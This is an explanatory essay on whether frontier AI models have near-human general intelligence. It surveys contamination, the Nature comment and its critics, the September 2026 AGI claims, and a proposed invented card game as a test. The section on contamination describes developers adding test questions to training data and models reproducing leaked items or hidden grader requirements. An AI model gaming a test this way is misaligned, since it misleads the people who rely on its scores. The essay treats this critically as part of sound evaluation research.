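# Do frontier AI models have near-human general intelligence? Evidence from tasks without images or recorded data

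## What is being claimed, and why test it without images or recorded data?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software, yet they fail at some tasks that most people find easy. According to the near-human view, the models already have general intelligence of roughly the human kind and level, and their odd failures have ordinary causes, such as difficulty interpreting images, missing data and weak memory. Opponents reply that the models succeed by drawing on a vast amount of memorized text, and that the failures show how little they can do when that text doesn't help.

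Many existing tests cannot settle whether frontier AI models have near-human general intelligence, because they rely on images or reuse material that the models may already have read. Tasks that require no vision, and that nobody had recorded before the test, come closer to settling it.

### How a frontier model learns

A frontier model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean material from across the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts the next word of a passage, and whenever it is wrong, an algorithm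 shifts the weights slightly so that it will predict similar passages better. After weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on chosen datasets and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced a rewarded answer. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check of the result. Automatic checks matter for testing because they let developers give a model practice at almost any game or puzzle that a program can score.

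The training data includes more than web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated.

After training, a model's weights don't change until the developer trains it again. A model in use can still learn in another sense, by working from text it is given, such as a manual, a set of rules or a record of earlier attempts. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's input. To carry anything over to the next session, the harness (the software that passes the model inputs and carries out its actions) has to save notes and feed them back. People have no separate training phase, so someone who spends an evening playing a new card game will still know most of the rules next week.

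In-context learning can be trivial, as when a few worked examples merely show a model the expected format of an answer. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, use "context learning" only for the harder task of acquiring new knowledge from long and complicated material, such as the legal system of an invented country, and then applying it to cases. *From Context to Skills* (2026) states the aim as solving tasks over unseen material "without any parameter update", meaning without changing the model's weights. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, looked inside models whose weights are public and found that they could encode new meanings from a text but still struggle to use them. Testing only whether a model can repeat a rule would miss that failure.

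### Three claims in one

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for the near-human view. This widely discussed comment in *Nature*, by a linguist and three academics in philosophy and computing, concludes that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Their meaning is therefore unclear, because "intelligent like us" combines at least three claims, each of which would need different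 evidence.

One claim is about breadth of competence, meaning that a model can do most of the mental tasks that people can do. Breadth is separate from skill. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that beat people at chess and could do nothing else. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes the same distinction by contrasting pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells him that AGI therefore came with language itself. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* accepts that the models are broader than earlier AI but rates them far below people. It gives the example of an unfamiliar house style, which people can adapt to but a model struggles with.

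Another claim is about how quickly a system learns new skills. Researchers call this sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the common example of a teenager who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions. Sample efficiency is also the main objection that the AGI researcher Joscha Bach raises in Musser's article. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better from it.

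The remaining claim, that AI models think like humans, is the hardest to define. In people, ability at one task often predicts ability at similar ones, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this is not true of AI. Musser also mentions that brain damage can take away a person's language and leave their ability to do mathematics and play chess intact, whereas a language model has no clear boundary between language and reasoning.

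One of these claims can be true while another is false. A system that had read everything could be very broad and still learn slowly, and a fast learner might reach the right answers in a way no person would. A good or bad result on a new task may therefore be evidence about only some of the claims. Invented tasks most directly test speed of learning, and a large enough variety of them also tests breadth. Scores alone can't establish likeness, so a tester also has to compare the model's mistakes with people's.

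### Why no recordings, and why no images

The *Nature* comment informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. A reader's comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects that a large enough look-up table could meet this definition. Nobody could build the complete table, but the objection still matters in practice. A model trained on most of the written record may have stored the answer to a question, or to a similar one, and an examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model worked it out. Non-digitised tasks, for which little or no text, code, recording or practice material existed, remove that doubt because a model cannot succeed on them by recall.

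Images raise the opposite problem, since they give failure too many possible causes. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, study jaggedness, the pattern in which a model excels at hard tasks and fails at easy ones. They express a model's result *x* as a distance from the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ:

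z = (x − μ) / σ

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 deviations above the human mean. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, it got 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a deviation of 22.8 points, or 1.02 below. Did it reason badly about the grids, or did it misread them? The score alone does not say. (Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.47 above the human mean on the same puzzles, and that does not say either.)

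One proposed explanation for such failures is that models lose visual information before they start reasoning. According to the technology site The Decoder, the researchers who built a set of visual tests named BabyVision blamed a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the models of the time translated a picture into language before reasoning about it and so lost any detail that words could not carry. One way to test this explanation is to pose the same problem in pictures and in words, as *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* did for many of its tests. Another is to use non-visual tasks, whose inputs can be put into words or symbols without losing anything that a person needs to solve them. If a model fails at such a task, poor visual processing cannot be the reason.

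Crossing the two conditions gives four kinds of task, each of which has an everyday example.

| | Recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual** | Naming the breed of a dog in a photograph | Deciding which box to pull out of a neighbour's overfull garage without bringing down the pile |
| **Non-visual** | Converting a cake recipe from cups to grams | Learning, over the telephone, a card game that a family made up last weekend |

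A model that succeeds with the recipe may be relying on memory. If it fails in the garage, the cause may be poor sight, poor reasoning about weight and balance, or both. Both ambiguities apply to the dog photograph. Only in the card game are success and failure reasonably easy to interpret, so the bottom right-hand corner of the table provides the fairest test of the near-human view.

Defenders of the view may object that the test is unfair, because they count missing data among the innocent causes of failure, and a non-digitised task is by definition one for which data are missing. Whether the objection holds depends on what the tester supplies. Neither a model nor a person can be expected to know a game they have never met. But if the lesson contains everything a person needs in order to play, both start level, and a model that still cannot play has failed to learn. Missing data is a much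 weaker excuse for that failure than for not knowing the game beforehand. The excuse regains some force where the lesson depends on unstated experience that most people have and no text records, such as how a wet rope feels, so a careful tester keeps such tasks separate.

Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, as Johnson describes it for the University of California, tested whether a machine could pass as human in a text-based conversation. Because the conversation was in text, the machine didn't need to see. The test didn't rule out answers recalled from existing writing, but that was hardly a worry before machines could read a large part of everything ever written.

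### How unrecorded is unrecorded?

"Never recorded" covers at least three different degrees of novelty, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new question in a familiar format, such as a school algebra word problem with new wording and numbers. The model's training data probably contains thousands of similar problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests for memorisation by checking whether a model can reconstruct parts of an item that the item's content does not imply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this far less often on newly generated questions than on existing tests. Fresh questions therefore guard against memorised answers, but a model can still solve them by applying a memorised method.

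A new format goes further because the tester invents the rules, as with a made-up language, game or body of law. The model has to learn how this kind of problem works before it can solve an instance. Testers still borrow from what they know, so an imaginary country's courts will resemble real courts, and an imaginary card game will probably have tricks and trumps.

The strongest case is a whole domain that nobody has recorded. For example, a hospital ward clerk knows which doctors answer a call at three in the morning and how to phrase the request so that they come. She learned this from colleagues and from her own mistakes, and it may never have appeared in any document. A tester cannot invent a domain like that, so someone has to find the people who have the knowledge and get them to put it into words.

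CL-bench combines these degrees. Dou and colleagues had experts produce material in three ways: inventing it, altering real content such as historical events or scientific definitions, and collecting niche or very recent content. Invented rule systems are new formats. Altered facts have an added advantage, because a model that relies on what it remembers will go wrong. Niche content is the weakest of the three, since content that is "largely not well-represented" in training data may still appear there. To check the whole set, the team posed the tasks without the accompanying material, and the model they tested solved fewer than 1%. This is good evidence that the answers were not already in its weights, but weaker evidence about whether it had already learned the general form of the problems.

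### Why a task does not stay unrecorded

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Web crawlers may copy the test files themselves. Blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions paraphrase the questions. Datasets for post-training may include similar questions and answers, and some developers deliberately add test questions to raise a score.

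The crudest form of leakage is easy to recognise. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from the programming test HumanEval, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers recovered 96% of the test from ERNIE and 9% from a comparable DeepSeek model. ERNIE had the highest average score of four models across 20 tests, but the lowest once the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

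Subtler traces appear after post-training. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, though a hidden grading program checks them. When the investigators asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. Textbooks print standard ranges for choirs, so this case alone is weak evidence. The results across all tasks are stronger evidence, because hidden requirements appeared in such lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3.

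Reworded copies are more common, and the usual filters miss most of them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. For every problem in one programming test and 76% of those in another, they found at least one training item that gave the same solution in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

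The same team then ran an experiment that bears on what counts as a new task. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the half it had trained on and by just as much on the other half. Accuracy did not change on a related test of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those puzzles from the start. Still, the result fits a familiar pattern in schools, where drilling past papers raises marks on next year's paper more than it raises understanding. Keeping the questions secret is not enough once the format is public, because practice on similar questions can raise scores on the secret ones too.

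A newly invented game may become a familiar format within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include tasks published that spring. Developers can also generate thousands of practice problems in any format they have seen.

### What a clean test needs

Testers should use newly made tasks and keep both the questions and the format private. They should also run the task once without the lesson, as Dou and colleagues did, to confirm that it can't be solved from memory.

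People and models should get the task in the same form. If the model reads the rules as text, the human volunteers should read the same text or hear it read aloud, with no extra demonstration. The form also shouldn't put people at a disadvantage. A list of coordinates for eighty coloured squares is technically text, but it handicaps people, who would normally take in the board at a glance. The best tasks are ones that people naturally handle by ear. Morris and colleagues distinguish a baseline of typical adults from one of experts. A game that nobody has played has no experts, so typical adults are the natural comparison for a claim about roughly human intelligence.

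The model and the human volunteers should both be able to remember earlier rounds. People do this without trying, but a model may lose that information if the harness drops earlier text. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% when software preserved its reasoning between requests. If the model may keep notes, the volunteers should be allowed to take them too.

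A single attempt at a task can mislead. Suppose one learner makes the right choice 85% of the time and another 70%. Over 20 independent choices each, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, nearly as large as the 15-point gap. Over 200 choices each, it falls to about 4 points, and the gap is clear. Repeating a test is easy with models, since a tester can run the same model a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts. A person can be a beginner at a given game only once, so testing humans requires many volunteers.

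Scores from strict marking need the same caution. *From Context to Skills* counts a task as solved only if the answer passes every item on a checklist, and CL-bench tasks have 16.6 items on average. A model or person with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would pass the whole checklist in about 43% of tasks. A low score under that rule may hide fairly good work, and it means little until people have taken the same test under the same rule.

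Finally, the test should measure learning over time, because a single final score cannot distinguish a learner who improved steadily from one who started with useful habits and never improved.

### A card game by telephone

Suppose someone invents a card game. Two players each hold five cards from a deck of sixteen, numbered 1 to 16. One player leads a card and the other answers. The higher card wins the trick, unless the two numbers add up to 17, in which case the lower card wins. The winner scores a point and leads the next trick.

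A tester reads these rules over the telephone to a volunteer who has never heard of the game, and sends a model the same words as text. Both may ask questions and keep notes. Each then plays thirty hands against the same simple computer opponent, with the tester announcing every card. Other volunteers and fresh copies of the model follow the same procedure.

Some hands are especially useful for showing whether a learner understands the game. Suppose the opponent leads a 12 and the learner holds a 5, a 9 and a 14. The 14 wins, but so does the 5, because 12 and 5 add up to the special total of 17. A player who has understood the game will usually play the 5 and save the 14 for later, while one relying on habits from ordinary card games will play the 14. The tester tracks, hand by hand, how often each learner plays the better card and when the mistakes stop. After the fifteenth hand, the tester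 announces that the special total is now 15 and records how long each learner keeps using the old rule. A week later, the tester calls again to see what each learner has retained with the help of its notes.

If the model plays well from the first few hands, it has learned a rule it could not have remembered. That would support the near-human view on speed of learning, but only for games that resemble many well-documented ones, since there are plenty of books and websites about trick-taking games. The volunteers have played such games too, so they share part of this advantage.

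If the model keeps wasting its 14s long after the volunteers have stopped, poor vision cannot be the cause, and neither can missing data, because the lesson included the rule. The model may still have forgotten the rule, which the tester can check by asking the model to state it. If the model states the rule correctly and then misplays the next trick, it has the problem Lepori and colleagues described, in which a model holds information but does not use it.

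A model could match people's scores without playing the way they do. For example, people might forget the special total mainly when they are leading, while the model might forget it mainly late in a hand. One card game also can't show much about breadth. Testing that would take dozens of invented tasks with little in common, and each would be useful only for a while. Once the testers publish a game's rules and some sample hands, they will need a new game for the next model.

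## What are the arguments that models already have human-level intelligence, and what are the replies?

The fullest case for the near-human view is the *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and two other academics. They argue that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge people. Co-workers infer that a new colleague understands her work from what she says and does, without looking inside her head.

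### The case made in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as doing well (depth) in several fields (breadth), such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They set no exact threshold because, as Daily Nous quotes them, any threshold would be arbitrary. Humans clearly have general intelligence, a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and a new system falls somewhere between the two or beyond.

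They then reject four demands that critics often make. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since a physicist can be intelligent without matching Einstein. It doesn't require every ability, since people count as intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. It also doesn't have to work the way a human brain works, or beat people at almost everything, which no individual person does.

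The evidence comes in three levels, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is what Turing's test would detect, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, judges in one such test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. The comment concludes that models have reached the first two levels, and that human-level intelligence doesn't require the third because very few people reach it.

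The comment defends only breadth, one of the three claims combined in "intelligent like us." It sets aside speed of learning, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. It also denies that a system has to think like a person. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect models to learn slowly and in peculiar ways.

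Many specialists don't accept that models already have human-level intelligence. According to ZDNet Korea, 76% of the AI researchers in a March 2025 survey thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague definitions, fear of what AI will do to people's lives, and commercial interests. These may explain why some people resist the conclusion, but they have no bearing on whether it is true.

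### Does good performance mean the same thing in a machine?

The argument depends on treating a machine's behaviour as the same kind of evidence as a person's. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying at Daily Nous, denies that it is. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree. If she learned that a large industry was making convincing imitation apples, she would need to look more closely, and it would be odd to call that bias. Maudlin says that knowing engineers built a system to produce human-like text is likewise a good reason to ask for more evidence than we would from a person.

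Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, which is why the test is informative. Nobody has shown that this link holds for language models, so the same score supports fewer conclusions about them.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus take this further in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the comment. They describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The reply also describes a comparison of how humans and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached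 the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even where the material was explicit about the uncertainty.

This is good evidence that those models judged differently from people, which is consistent with the comment. It counts against their competence only if knowing when to withhold judgment is part of judging sources well, and most newspaper editors would say it is.

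Chen and colleagues reasonably reply to the pigeon comparison that the birds had one skill, while the models have hundreds. The more varied the skills, the harder it is to explain each one as a separate trick. However, the training data is about as varied as the skills. Good performance on tasks without recorded data would most strengthen the case for general intelligence, because training data couldn't explain the variety of those skills.

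### How well do the comment's other answers hold up?

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved unpublished mathematics problems, and that training in programming improves their reasoning in other fields. They also complain that critics concede each success and then predict failure at the next step.

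The mathematical evidence has become much stronger since they wrote. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The training data couldn't have contained the solution, because nobody had found one. Marcus and his colleagues had played down earlier successes on the ground that some open problems stay open because they are obscure, but this problem is famous. Still, the model was doing a familiar kind of work. Mathematics is among the best-documented subjects in the world, and a computer can check a proof.

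Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, argues that producing something new proves little about intelligence. Suppose an ice-cream seller records her sales on days between 15 and 25 degrees and fits a straight line to them. The line gives a sensible prediction for 22.3 degrees, even if she never recorded a day at that temperature, and nobody would call the line intelligent. It also gives a prediction for minus 10 degrees, which may be a negative number of ice creams. Briggs concludes that all such models lack intelligence, but a simple system's limits need not apply to a complicated one. The example does show that a test has to include cases outside the range of the old data where the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer.

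Other critics say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues respond that having one only means being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. A current model correctly predicts that if you drop a glass and a pillow on a tiled floor, only the glass will break. At Daily Nous, Ali Hasan objects that this response ignores the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rulebook. Regardless of Searle's argument, the glass is a poor example because people have written so much about broken glasses that a model could answer from memory. A better question would be about a newly invented world in which, for example, objects break only if they land on something softer than themselves.

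One objection is that models understand only words. The comment replies that this is out of date, since developers now also train models on images and other data. Defenders of the near-human view should use this reply with care, because the more strongly they claim that models understand images, the less they can blame models' mistakes on poor vision. The two claims are compatible, since training on images doesn't guarantee good vision, but each limits how strongly defenders can make the other.

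The comment concedes that models don't set their own goals or act unprompted. It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise even though it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks this argument is much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. If so, a language model couldn't qualify even in principle.

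Conner's requirement combines the ability to start things unprompted with the ability to work out what to aim for in an unfamiliar situation. A test can leave out the first, since nobody thinks less of a card player for waiting to be invited to a game. The second does seem to be part of intelligence, and models have some of it. Astra succeeded at most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players must discover the goal for themselves. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems can't do this in principle.

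Models tend to state falsehoods, but Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi replies that models make a different kind of error. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge ends. A tester could measure this difference by asking learners of a new game how sure they are of each move.

### Could the whole performance be a simulation?

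The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks the comment fails, regardless of its evidence, because its definition of intelligence has three faults. The definition is circular if a "cognitive task" is one that requires intelligence. It is also too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" fails to exclude pyrite. And it lists what intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, instead of saying what intelligence is. Feser defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

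Listing the tasks easily answers the charge of circularity. The charge about mimicry is more serious, and Feser supports it with an analogy to stage magic. Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion, which can't produce real magic however good the trick is. Feser says that a computer likewise responds only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data or better algorithms would make its simulation of intelligence more convincing without making the intelligence real.

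The analogy works because somebody knows how the trick is done, but nobody fully knows how language models do what they do. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics behind the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". One of Feser's readers also asked him how children get to meaning when they learn language from sounds and gestures, which are as physical as anything in a computer. Feser holds that the human intellect is not wholly physical. Anyone who shares that belief will find his argument strong, but others will want to know what a brain does that a machine couldn't.

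Feser's essay doesn't name any task that a computer could never perform. He says that AI programs often get "tripped up" by nuances, but he allows that more data might fix such mistakes. A perfect score on every invented task would therefore not count against his position.

### Human-level, apart from eyes and memory?

Some people who work with coding agents hold a narrower version of the near-human view. They say that current models already have general intelligence but that two handicaps hide it. The first is poor perception, since most models take in text and single images but not continuous sight and sound. The second is a limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can work with at once. An intelligent person would also make strange mistakes if she had to give advice from a dark room with only a few photographs, and every hour forgot all but a rough summary of the conversation.

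Sceptics reply that better vision and a longer memory would not fix the main weakness. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model excellent at the tasks it practises, but that on other tasks it relies on in-context learning, which is more general but much weaker. They therefore expect its abilities to stay uneven until developers fix each gap by hand.

One set of scores helps show how much the two handicaps could explain. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones and underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from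 August 2025, scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 |

GPT-5 fell 43 points short. Vision accounts for 6 of those points and the three kinds of memory for another 22. Together they make up 28 points, or about two-thirds of the shortfall, which is fairly good support for the narrower view. But this count is generous, because the retrieval score penalises a model for making things up, which isn't quite the same as forgetting. Without retrieval, vision and the other two kinds of memory account for 22 points, about half of the shortfall.

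GPT-5 would have scored 63 with perfect vision and no other change, so poor vision explains only part of its shortfall. These figures are more than a year old, and they come largely from familiar kinds of test, so some of a model's points may come from practice.

### Is there a single scale at all?

The total score in *A Definition of AGI* depends on the choice to use equal weights. GPT-5 would have scored 51% if the two kinds of long-term memory counted double, and 64% if reading, writing and mathematics counted double instead.

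Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. They consider a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many goals in many settings. There are countless possible goals and settings, and they see no neutral way to sort and weight them, so any single number for a system's intelligence is partly invented.

The best-known attempt to supply neutral weights is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007:

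intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(e)

The sum runs over every environment *e* that a computer could simulate. V(e) is the system's expected performance in *e*, and K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *e*. Simpler environments count for more, and adding 10 bits to the program's length divides the weight by 1,024. Program length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language changes the weights. The formula makes the idea precise, but no one could run it as a test, partly because there is no general method for calculating K.

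Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar from strange intelligence instead of using a scale. Familiar intelligence has the strengths and weaknesses we know from people. Strange intelligence combines superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others. Even within one subject, it sometimes combines great insight with a blunder that few people would make. They expect AI to be strange in this way. If they are right, neither an absurd mistake nor brilliance at one kind of task shows whether a system has general intelligence.

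This is a useful correction to both sides, although it could be used to excuse every failure. But if intelligence means success across a wide range of goals and environments, as they define it, then one blunder is only weak evidence against it, while failure at most of a large and varied set of new tasks would be strong evidence.

A related argument is that human intelligence is itself specialised. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long said so, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point, drawing on the psychologist Howard Gardner. People learn to speak without effort but find abstract logic hard. Their working memory is tiny, they read and calculate slowly, and they quickly lose skills they don't use. They seem general to themselves because they mostly attempt things that people can do. On this view, "near-human general intelligence" is a muddled phrase, because it makes one species'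 talents the standard for all minds. Chen and colleagues mention the idea that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

Chess, contract law and calculus are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet ordinary people learn such things. Human learning must therefore be somewhat flexible, even if it has limits. This allows a modest comparison between people and models, based on how well each handles tasks that neither was specially prepared for.

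Others would drop the word "intelligence" and measure only generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do and how reliably. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework partly does this by grading breadth and performance separately. Measuring generality avoids the argument about mimicry, so people who disagree about minds can still agree about results. But someone still has to choose which tasks to count, and those tasks must be new to the system to rule out recall.

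### Marcus's case

Marcus objects less to the idea of general intelligence than to the claim that anyone has built it. With Quattrociocchi and Capraro, he argues that the term originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that some researchers and companies have diluted it to mean high scores on standard tests. Those scores can mislead because developers train models on similar material. The three cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions.

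They also point to slow economic effects, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But small early gains are weak evidence of how capable a technology is, because companies can take years to reorganise around it.

These points rest on a view of the mind that Marcus described at the Royal Society in 2025. According to R&D World, he said that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model relies on one method for everything. He has argued since 1998 that such systems often go wrong outside the range of their training. Unlike Feser's position, this view can be tested because it predicts behaviour, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games already count against its strongest form.

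### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's Greg Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a blurry notion. He said the important thing is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he regards where it stores what it learns, in its weights or in written notes, as a detail.

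Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang also declared that AGI had arrived. He had earlier used a modest definition of AGI, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and had said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. Huang also has a financial stake in the answer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra. That is a reason to examine his claim closely, but it doesn't make the claim false.

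Much of the argument that followed was about what "AGI" means. OpenAI has defined it in at least two ways, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, finds a similar problem there, saying that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they meant the same thing.

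The AGI Society tried to avoid a dispute over the definition of AGI by comparing Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for it. None of those tests is generally accepted. For some, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and for others nobody had tested Astra at all. The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements, as someone might do with the proposed Navier–Stokes solution. It concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* That conclusion is sound given the evidence, but it leaves open how Astra would do on the tests it hasn't taken.

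The consultancy Forrester went further and classed Astra as an early and barely competent form of AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Its analysts admit that what Astra learns lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, they accuse Marcus of raising his standard for AGI, saying that he helped to develop *A Definition of AGI* but now appeals to ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus and Miles Brundage, who devised the tasks, would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The accusation has some merit, because a standard that few people could meet doesn't test for human-level ability. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he named no standard.

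Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered a simpler test, which is whether anyone can find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He told Information Age he was sure someone would. He is probably right, but if intelligence can be strange, a handful of such failures would not settle whether Astra has human-level intelligence.

### What would each view lead us to expect?

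Most of these positions imply something about how well models would do on tasks that need no sight and that nobody has recorded, even where their defenders haven't said what.

| Position | What to expect on new, non-visual tasks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Models do about as well as ordinary adults on most tasks, with some odd errors | Widespread failure after a complete lesson |
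| Human-level apart from eyes and memory | Models do well on short tasks and worse as the material outgrows their memory | Frequent failure on short tasks |
| Marcus | Scores fall as tasks move away from the training data | Models match people on many unlike tasks without special preparation |
| Strange intelligence | Models find different tasks hard from the ones people find hard | Models and people struggle with the same tasks |
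| Specialised humans | People also do badly when a task doesn't suit human habits | People do equally well whatever the task |
| Generality without intelligence | No particular result | Nothing, since it is a proposal about what to measure |
| Feser | No particular score | No score could |

A tester could use the invented card game to separate several of these views by changing one thing at a time. One version would keep the game short but use a stranger rule, in which the lower card wins whenever an even number won the previous trick. Another would keep the original rule but run for several hundred hands, with no notes allowed. If the model's main handicap is poor memory, it should play well under the strange rule but get worse over the long match. If Marcus is right, it should make mistakes under the strange rule from the first hands, when it has very little to remember.

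## Are failures of sight separate from failures of thought?

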